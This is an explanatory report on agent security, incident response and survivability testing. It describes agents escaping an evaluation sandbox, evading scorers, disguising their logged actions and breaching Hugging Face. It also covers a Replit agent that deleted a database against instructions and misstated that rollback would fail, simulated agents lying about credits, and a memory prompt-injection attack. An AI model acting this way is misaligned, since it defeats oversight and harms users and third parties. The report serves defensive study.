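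The attacker in these tests was unusually powerful because it could write a harmful step directly into the agent's plan and put it back after every revision. When the harmful text arrived in a tool's results instead, as in ordinary prompt injection, attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time without enforcement and 0.9% with it. The scoring also counts an attack as defeated when the run ends, even though the user's task ends too. When an attacker could try eight versions, 55% to 61% of attacks evaded even the best of the four defences with enforcement on.

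Wang also gives a formula for the minimum attack success rate, 1 − p_d × p_e, where p_d is the probability that the reviewer flags an attack and p_e is the probability that the software stops the run after a flag. The reviewers flagged about 71% of attacks, so the minimum should be nearly 100% without enforcement and about 29% with it. The measured rates were well below these minimums, at 48.3% and 10.8%, yet the paper presents them as confirmation. The formula leaves out two effects: several rounds of review gave the reviewer more than one chance to flag an attack, and the agents sometimes dropped the harmful step unprompted. The measured rates still support the simpler point that a better detector is of little use if nothing acts on its warnings.

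### Does the gap explain the Emergence World failures?

Wang makes a larger claim in the paper's subtitle, that the enforcement gap is "the mechanism behind Emergence World failures". Emergence World is a simulated town in which agents move about, trade, vote and keep long-term memories. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents could steal, fight and burn down buildings, although their instructions forbade it. They could also die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

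| Model running the agents | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Active government, no crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes throughout the run |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no working government |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Many crimes at first, then few |

The five worlds had the same rules and enforcement and differed only in the model, so comparing them can't show what enforcement does. Wang ran no experiments in Emergence World, and an appendix describes the comparison with it as only an analogy. The causal claim therefore has no direct support. Testing it would require several runs of the same world with the same model, with software blocking the forbidden actions in some runs and only the instructions forbidding them in others.

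That test might well show a benefit for the Grok world, since an agent can't burn down a building if the software refuses the call. Enforcement probably wouldn't have saved the GPT-5-mini agents, though. None of them cast a vote, so they must have died from lack of energy, which a monitor that only blocks actions couldn't have prevented.

Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models. They report one representative run per world and say that the exact numbers varied between runs but the general outcome stayed the same.

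The worlds show that an agent's behaviour can depend on which agents it lives with. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude's agents had no violations among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*. The change for Claude is too small to mean much, and all these figures come from single runs. Still, a safety test on one agent alone may not predict what it will do after two weeks among others.

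### Failures that pass every step

Some failures contain no single step that a checker would reject. The Claude world had no crimes, but a comparison with the town's accounts confirmed 18 cases in which an agent told others it had no credits left and asked for some when it still had credits to spend. Sending messages and accepting gifts are both allowed, so a monitor would have had to compare the messages with the accounts to detect the false claims.

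Suppose the bill-paying agent works for a month without a restart. It can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Slow failure | Example | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted memory | On day 2 the agent saves a wrong account number for a supplier. Every later payment matches the saved number. | Look up the account in the supplier register before each payment |
| Stale permission | A manager approves payments to a contractor on day 3. The contract ends on day 10, and the agent pays again on day 20. | Give approvals an expiry date and check them again when the agent acts |
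| Shifting goal | The agent starts by paying correct invoices on time. After some complaints about late fees, it pays doubtful invoices early. | Compare its work with the original request, stored where the agent can't edit it |
| Permitted steps, forbidden total | Payments above €5,000 need approval. The agent pays one supplier €4,900 three times in a day. | Keep a running total for each supplier |

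Memory is probably the most common route. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents kept the faulty information and reused it. Storing a guess can also make it look more reliable than it is, because the record no longer shows that it was a guess. That is why recording the source of each stored fact was most often the most direct control in their study. A rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected most of the fabrications.

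An agent's goals can shift without anyone intending it. When the context fills up, many harnesses have a model replace the older part with a summary. "Ask a manager before paying more than €5,000" could become "a manager approves large payments", and after another round "large payments have approval". Each version differs only slightly from the last, so a check that compares each summary only with the previous one may accept them all. The slow attack on the maintenance agent's sensor readings worked the same way. Comparing every summary with the original instruction would reveal the change.

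Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues that software supervising an agent must therefore track the whole run, including earlier decisions, tool results and the software's own past interventions. This position paper reports no measurements, but the running total in the table shows why the argument is sound. Trace contracts, which test conditions on a recorded run, are one way to apply it.

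A month of work may produce more history than any model can read at once, so the supervisor has to work from selected facts, and somebody has to decide in advance which ones. The supervisor also has to collect those facts itself, because if it relies on the agent's summary that "large payments have approval", it will let the next large payment through whether or not anyone approved it.

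## What have real incidents shown?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of the breach, and outside researchers have examined some of the records. The breach can therefore be studied like any other accident, by asking which boundary should have held, how long people took to notice, what ended it and what nobody could restore.

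The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, also with reduced safeguards. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but could get software packages from an internal service that OpenAI hosted.

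Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the boundary failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to three failures, all involving the package service.

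The first was an unchecked indirect path. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package service.

Runs that were supposed to be separate also shared the service. An agent could leave text there for others to find, so word of a weakness that one agent discovered soon spread to hundreds of agents, and their sandboxes could fail together.

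Finally, the agents had wider access than their work required. They needed to download packages, but the service also let them contact arbitrary outside addresses. Excess access also worsened the damage at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The test itself was also flawed. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. A persistent agent with an impossible task will keep trying, and as it runs out of intended approaches, it will increasingly try unintended ones. Removing broken tasks, or letting agents report that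 a task can't be done, would have given them less reason to look for ways around the sandbox, even if the sandbox itself stayed the same.

### Detection was often faster than the decision to stop

The Hugging Face breach was one of several related episodes in OpenAI's research environment:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | First sign at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | The internet | An internal team noticed at about the time it happened | OpenAI reports no stop |
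| 26 June to 5 July | Administrator control of the package service | An alert on 27 June | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after it had crashed |
| 8 to 13 July | The internet, then Hugging Face | None until 19 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July |
| 19 July | Administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

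In June, monitoring raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. The agents kept their access for about nine days in total, until the service crashed under their activity. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

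In the next episode, OpenAI had no alert to act on. The agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and OpenAI took 12 days to work out that the agents might be responsible for the breach. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The agents had begun their attack before the alert, but the worst of it came during those hours, when they read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underneath their container and created an administrator account. Control Room wouldn't have shortened the wait for someone to decide to stop the runs. In the September incident described earlier, the alert also came quickly but the stop was slow.

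Hugging Face responded more quickly than OpenAI. The agents first obtained secrets from its systems early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, gives the time of detection only as earlier that week. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. If Hugging Face's response ended the activity, the company took at most about two and a half days to stop it. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

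The response may not be what ended the activity. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and they don't know why. Part of the attack may have ended when the test did.

### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI's response in early July looked like a sound recovery. It took the compromised package service offline, preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy of the service. It also stopped giving every new job the same login and blocked the routes the agents had used. The new copy came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day.

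Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents had regained internet access by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new service started. OpenAI had closed the known holes, but the agents still depended on a large shared service that could contact the outside world, and they found other holes in it.

Rebuilding the package service also couldn't remove what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the improvised message board and reach the internet. Its later review of one training run found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure had become more common as training went on, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded it. Recovery plans for conventional software cover programs, data and credentials, but for an agent still in training they may also have to cover the model's weights.

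On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its credentials. OpenAI didn't notice the theft, so it didn't replace the key. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the stolen material where the earlier agents had left it and used it to regain administrator access. Ending the first group's runs wasn't enough to cut off access, because other agents could still use what that group had stolen.

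The second response went much further. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. It blocked ExploitGym from running, at first denied all outbound network access to jobs in that environment, and later removed the package service from it. Researchers lost a convenient tool, but removing the service eliminated the dependency that the first repair had kept.

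Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI had shut down the known jobs involving the research model's family by 23 July and stopped all training and inference for the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. A stop order covers only the copies that someone has listed, and a laboratory that saves versions throughout training may have many such copies.

### What Hugging Face could and couldn't restore

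Hugging Face regained control over its own systems by fixing the two flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing the affected credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean.

They couldn't make the exposed data secret again. OpenAI reports that its agents downloaded four private code repositories. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, they also accessed five customer datasets that seemed connected with the test. Source code, unlike a password, can't be replaced once it has leaked. The agents had also moved some private material through public pages, so deleting OpenAI's copies may not have removed every copy.

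During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models from outside providers, but their safeguards, working as intended, blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and reports finishing in hours what would usually take days. A recovery plan should therefore include testing the recovery tools on realistic attack data before anyone depends on them.

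### Where containment or rollback worked

Some boundaries held during the breach. One agent obtained a temporary credential for a single Hugging Face machine. It could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its attempts to see more of the cluster or read the secrets stored there. Least privilege worked as intended on this route, but other agents got much further with credentials that allowed more.

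The agents took complete control of an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, which had required no login. Modal has confirmed that they didn't compromise its platform or the isolation between customers. That isolation protected Modal's other customers but not Hugging Face, because the application could still connect to the internet and the agents used it as a base for their attack. A designer who isolates an application from its neighbours also has to decide which outside systems it may connect to.

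Replacing credentials also worked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found among the agents' files when OpenAI contacted it about them on 20 July.

The agents planted a tampered software image in OpenAI's shared store, under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no sign that any other job had used it, but doesn't say that a safeguard prevented this, so the good outcome looks more like luck.

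The best-known successful rollback followed a smaller incident in July 2025. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no more changes. That instruction was the only boundary, because the agent's permissions allowed it to delete the data. When Lemkin asked whether recovery was possible, the agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, so he nearly didn't try one. He tried it anyway, and it restored the database because the saved copy was out of the agent's reach. Replit then announced that it would keep development databases separate from live ones.

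### Eleven attacks on commercial products

The Hugging Face breach had no outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also analyses eleven attacks in which an outsider could manipulate a commercial product, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and several coding agents. For each one, the paper marks which security principles failed:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks in which it failed |
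|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data goes only where the policy allows | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker can't alter the parts that enforce the policy | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to approve or configure things wrongly | 2 |

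In one attack, text planted on a website or in a document added a false entry to the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. Closing the page didn't stop this, because the instruction was saved in storage that the app trusted. The app could also contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it.

The pattern supports controlling where data goes, but less strongly than eleven out of eleven suggests. The paper defines information-flow failure broadly enough to include an agent acting on instructions from an unknown source. That is close to the definition of prompt injection, so a collection made up largely of prompt injections will nearly always show this failure. The count for least privilege is more informative because an attack can succeed without excess permissions, and the paper marks no least-privilege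 failure in five of the eleven cases.

The smaller counts are also approximate, because the paper's written accounts of three attacks differ from its summary. Using the written accounts would change each of the last four counts by one. For example, the written account of the ChatGPT memory attack includes a failure of least privilege that the summary leaves out.

Ten of the eleven cases come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. They show what a skilled person looking for this kind of flaw can find, but they aren't a random sample of attacks. The paper doesn't report how many users lost data.

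### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports seldom include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so they usually can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If one company reports three escapes and another reports none, the first may have worse containment, or it may run a hundred times as many agents or monitor them more closely.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments behind the July breach. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% joined the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. These figures don't apply to other agents, because the test included impossible tasks and the agents influenced one another. They do show that a low rate per agent can offer little protection, since 3.5% or fewer of the agents were enough to breach another company.

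Reports also over-represent failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Few companies would publish a report about a monitor that stopped an agent at its first forbidden request, and undetected failures go unreported. OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were investigating the same event partly because the credentials in their separate records matched. If Hugging Face had kept worse logs, its attacker might have remained unidentified.

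The setting limits what the breach can show about ordinary products. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that its production instructions and harness reduce a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also reports that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Both findings are plausible, but OpenAI tested its own safeguards after it knew what to look for. A review of old records also can't show whether agents would have tried something else after a refusal in a live run.

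The July breach of the sandbox is more direct evidence about research environments, where developers remove safeguards on purpose. A sandbox there has to contain a model at its most capable and least restrained.

Wijk and colleagues investigated in detail, but they could examine only part of what happened. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the later attack on its own cluster and the company's response, and could redact non-public information. The researchers had about 1,300 long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that their data missed some of the activity.

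The agents under investigation had altered some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one of its actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records, a difference that matters to anyone reconstructing an incident from an agent's transcript. Hugging Face was able to check the agents' records against its own platform's logs, which is a good reason to keep at least one record that the agent can't write to.

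The investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that accepts the first explanation might move the solutions somewhere safer, which would do little to stop agents trying to fool the scorer. Closing the route out of the sandbox would help in either case.

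## How can a builder show that a system will survive?

OpenAI's repaired package service passed its first tests in July, but those tests covered only a few of the routes an agent might try, and agents got out through other holes within two days. To show convincingly that a system will survive, its builder has to work out which failures would defeat the mission, cause those failures on purpose, and repeat the tests when the system changes.

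### How the Sentinel analysis worked

The SEI's method, Survivable Network Analysis, looks for components that the mission depends on and that an attacker could also damage. It has four steps:

1. **Define the mission and the architecture.** The analysts list the normal uses of the system and trace each one through the design, noting which components it passes through.
2. **Find the essential components.** They choose the services that can't wait and the data that must stay intact, and mark the components on those traces.
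3. **Find the components open to compromise.** They write intrusion scenarios and trace those through the design in the same way.
4. **Examine the overlap.** A component on both lists is a *softspot*. For each scenario, the analysts ask how the system resists the attack, recognises it and recovers from it.

Ellison and colleagues applied these steps to Sentinel, the program for mental health treatment plans, just as its developers were starting to implement the design. The essential service was viewing a plan, and it depended on the reporting engine and the database. The team then chose five attacks:

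- An intruder swaps the patient identification on two plans.
- An insider changes plans through another program that shares the database.
- A stranger uses a terminal that somebody left logged in.
- An intruder corrupts much of the database.
- An intruder destroys the Sentinel software.

The softspots were the reporting engine and the stored treatment plans. The team listed the existing and recommended defences against each attack in a table called a *survivability map*, which made the gaps easy to see. For example, if another program changed a plan, Sentinel could not detect the change, because it checked plans when saving them but not when reading them back. The only way to recover was to start over or to find an early backup and verify every entry.

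One recommendation helped with three of the five attacks. Sentinel would store a cryptographic checksum (a short code computed from a plan's contents) with each plan and verify it whenever somebody opened the plan. The team also proposed a small separate program that could display plans while Sentinel was down, and a new requirement with two time limits for viewing a plan, one for normal conditions and one for recovery. It left the developers to set the limits.

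The map also recorded assumptions. The only existing way to recognise the stranger at the terminal depended on somebody becoming suspicious of an unusual number of refused requests. If nobody looked at the refusals, Sentinel had no defence in that cell of the table. With this assumption written down, the developers could check whether anybody was looking.

The customer liked the recommendations, but the study reports no test of the modified system. It therefore shows that the method can find weaknesses in a design, but not how much the changes would have helped in a real attack.

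### The same steps for an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. (The shop and all its figures are invented.) The agent's mission is to pay customers what the shop owes them within 14 days of a return, and to pay nobody else.

The agent answers questions, reads complaints, offers vouchers, pays refunds and reports to the accounts department. Its only essential job is paying refunds for goods that the warehouse has received, because the other jobs can wait a few days. The essential asset is the ledger of refunds already paid. A routine refund passes through the warehouse record, the order database, the ledger and the payment connector, which is the program that sends requests to the bank. It doesn't need the language model if a fixed program can pay routine refunds.

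The Sentinel team considered only attacks, but a refund agent also has to survive accidents. A short survivability map might look like this:

| Scenario | Resistance | Recognition | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to refund €900 | The connector refuses refunds above the order price | A nightly program compares refunds with warehouse records | Ask the bank to return the money |
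| A worker marks unreturned goods as received | None | A monthly stock count | Correct the record and bill the customer |
| The agent crashes after a payment, before recording it | Each return has one payment key, so a retry can't pay twice | Compare the ledger with the bank statement | Add the missing entry |
| The model's provider is down for four hours | None | Replies fail validation | The fixed program pays routine refunds, and the rest wait |

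The softspots are the payment connector, the warehouse record and the ledger. The model is the easiest part to manipulate, but the shop can do without it for a day. The warehouse record probably needs the most attention, because both the nightly comparison and the fallback program rely on it and the map shows nothing to stop a dishonest worker from changing it. A second signature for expensive returns would fill that gap.

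### Causing faults on purpose

The map describes what should happen. *Fault injection* tests whether it does: engineers deliberately cause a fault in a test copy of the system and watch how the rest responds. For the refund agent, they could corrupt a tool result, so that the order lookup returns €400 for a €40 item. They could take the ledger offline, or revoke the payment credential halfway through a batch. After each fault they would measure five things:

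- **Detection:** the share of faults that the system notices, and how soon.
- **Spread:** how many other records or components end up with wrong information.
- **Essential service retained:** the number of refunds paid on time with the fault, divided by the number paid on time without it.
- **Recovery success:** the share of runs after which the ledger, the bank statement and the warehouse record agree again.
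- **Recovery time:** how long it takes to reach that point.

Suppose the engineers corrupt the price in 200 runs. The connector's limit doesn't help, because it uses the same wrong price. A comparison with the customer's original card payment stops 184 of the refunds. The other 16 go out because those customers had bought several items in one payment, so a €400 refund looked possible. The nightly program finds 12 of the 16. The shop could truthfully report a detection rate of 98%, but it noticed only 92% of the faults before the money left. If it gets the money back in nine of the 16 cases, recovery works in just over half of the runs that need it.

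A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. If none of n independent runs fails, the failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 200 runs produce no failures, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to faults like the ones they injected, and an attacker who adapts will look for a different one.

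Several of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier used fault injection, although each covered only part of the list. Huang, Zhou and colleagues put mistakes into agents' messages, and Pandey and Singh simulated provider failures mid-conversation; both studies measured how much of the service continued. Wu and colleagues interrupted workflows between taking an action and recording it, and Chen and colleagues returned false timeout errors, to test whether recovery worked. None of the four studies measured recovery time, which the shop would need to know for a refund due on Friday. The results also come from different systems, so a builder can't combine them into an estimate for a new one, but can use the experiments as a list of faults to try.

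### When test results go out of date

Suppose the refund agent passes every test in March. In June the payment company starts reading amounts in euros instead of cents, so a request for 4000, which used to mean €40, now means €4,000. Nobody has changed the agent, but the March results no longer show that it is safe.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, call this problem evidence decay. They describe three common causes: the agent's memory or retrieved information drifts, a tool changes, or the surroundings and workload change. They argue that builders should state in advance which changes invalidate a result, which warning signs are enough to act on, and how much to retest. Otherwise a monitor can detect a change without anyone knowing whether the old approval still stands.

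Their review also measured how much research addresses this. They classified 262 papers, published between January 2019 and March 2026, by main subject and by the kinds of method used:

| Main subject | Papers | Papers that use runtime monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as completing tasks | 105 | 8 |
| Safety | 61 | 32 |
| Several agents working together | 47 | 10 |
| Regulation and assurance | 35 | 6 |
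| Change over time | 14 | 2 |

Runtime monitoring is the second most common of the six kinds of method that Mirto and colleagues counted, though far behind benchmarks (58 uses against 183). But little of this research uses monitors to decide whether earlier evidence still holds. They also cite a review of 49 healthcare agents that found almost none could detect such drift.

These counts measure how much researchers have published, not how good the work is. Only one reviewer screened the papers. Each paper could have only one main subject, so a safety paper that also dealt with change over time would count only under safety. The number of monitors in safety papers is high partly because the classification put runtime enforcement under safety.

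Monitoring a live system can renew the evidence, but slowly. In an invented example from Mirto and colleagues, two of an agent's 25 recommendations are unsafe, a rate of 8%. Even if the recommendations were independent, the true rate could be from about 2% to 25%, and recommendations made in one session usually aren't independent. The reviewers therefore use the rate to decide when to test again, but say the system should immediately block any action that breaks a hard limit, whatever the rate.

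### Turning the evidence into a safety case

Someone still has to explain why the test results justify deploying the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

For the refund agent, one part might run as follows:

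- **Claim:** no error by the model can cost the shop more than €2,000 in a day.
- **Argument:** money leaves only through the payment connector, which refuses every refund after the daily total reaches €2,000, and the agent can't change the connector.
- **Evidence:** tests of the limit, a list of the agent's permissions, and the results of attempts to get around the connector.
- **Assumption:** the agent has no other way to give away anything of value.

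The agent can also issue vouchers, so the assumption is false, and the claim would fail even if every test result were correct. A reviewer who read only the test results might miss this, but a reviewer can look for and challenge an assumption that is stated explicitly.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models behave in new and complicated ways at each level of capability.

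The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards under three headings. *Alignment training* should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. Automated graders also shouldn't see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions. For *containment*, developers should use saved versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes. *Monitoring* should alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it does harm. Developers should also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

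These proposals address several of the failures in July. But they cover only reinforcement learning, so a builder who wants a safety case for a finished product can't rely on them. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases into its process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

### Do the layers fail independently?

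Safety cases often rest on several layers of protection. As with the three copies of a model that checked payments, the argument is weakest where it assumes that the layers fail separately. The probability that three layers fail together is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

where A, B and C are the failures of the three layers. Suppose the first layer fails 1% of the time, the second fails in half of those cases, and the third fails in half of the cases that remain. All three then fail together in 0.25% of cases, compared with one in a million if each failed 1% of the time independently. Each layer could still have an overall failure rate of 1%, so separate tests of the three layers wouldn't reveal the problem.

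OpenAI makes the more modest claim that extra layers reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. That can be true even if the layers are partly dependent, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. Some dependence is likely. OpenAI points out that monitoring works better when a model states its intentions in its reasoning, so if alignment fails and a model learns to conceal a plan, monitoring gets weaker too. Containment and monitoring can also fail together if an agent escapes its sandbox and gains control of the machine that stores the logs.

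The layers of a monitoring system can also share a weakness. According to Business Today, OpenAI uses probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that read its reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents that can read the full transcript. A misleading transcript could deceive both the reviewers and the investigators. The probes don't read the transcript, so they may add more protection than a second reviewer would.

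Fault injection is one way to measure this. Engineers can deliberately make one layer fail and then test the others. For example, they could give a model a hidden goal, tell it how the monitor works, and count how often the monitor still detects an escape attempt. OpenAI does part of this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. No published study appears to measure how often the layers around an AI agent fail together. Until one does, a cautious builder would base the argument on the strongest single layer and treat the others as an unmeasured margin of safety.

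### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, NIST (which sets US technical standards), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a guide to incidents in which agents act outside their limits. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call such a system a "super intelligence agent".

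The guide defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An unauthorised payment can qualify, but actions that result from a prompt injection don't, because the agencies count the attacker's text as an instruction. If the refund agent pays €900 because of a planted sentence, the shop has an ordinary security incident, whereas the shop may have a control incident if the agent makes the same payment unprompted and in breach of its rules. The shop may not be able to tell which it is until well after it has had to respond, as the SEI observed about attacks and accidents.

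For the preparation stage, the agencies recommend least privilege, single-use infrastructure and a strict list of permitted network addresses. They advise designers to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. They also recommend running drills and using both people and AI systems to test the controls, but using AI systems only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm a critical system.

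The advice on recovery comes closest to asking for proof of survivability. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the steps before a restart:

1. Rebuild from verified copies of the model, the harness and the tool settings.
2. Fix or report the flaws that the agent exploited.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.
4. Test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
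5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

The agencies add that recovery from an incident during training shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect next time. This addresses the problem OpenAI had in July, when rebuilding a service couldn't remove what the model had learned.

Step 4 is a useful minimum, but a replay tests only the route the agent took last time. OpenAI's repaired service might well have passed a replay, since the company had blocked the routes the agents had used. A builder should also let a capable agent look for new routes.

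The guide is less useful to companies harmed by outside agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the monitoring advice covers the model, harness, host and network but leaves out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. Records of how these are used are valuable because the agent usually can't write to them. The writer has a commercial interest in the subject, but Hugging Face's logs served this purpose in July.

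For companies that use agents but don't build them, CISA and its partners recommend limited autonomy, layered defences and continuous monitoring. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes their May 2026 document as advising organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. None of this guidance specifies how much evidence a builder needs. Official work on that question is still at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and an update of the general incident-response guidelines as future work.

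### What EU law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of these measures compulsory for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that screen job applicants and safety components in the electricity supply. Several articles bear on survivability:

| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| 9 | The provider tests it against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance |
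| 14 | The people overseeing it can, where appropriate, interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state |
| 15 | It is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resists attempts to manipulate it |
| 72 | The provider monitors its performance throughout its lifetime |

Article 15 adds that providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require it in every case. This is sensible because a recruitment system can stop when it fails, while a controller in a power station may have to keep running. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which is close to the SEI's resistance, recognition and recovery.

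The Act sets no failure rate or recovery time. Article 9 leaves the provider to choose suitable thresholds, so two providers could test similar systems to very different standards. Fault-injection results are a natural way to support a claim of resilience, but the Act doesn't require them.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have to ask for test results in the contract with the supplier and decide which faults the supplier should test.
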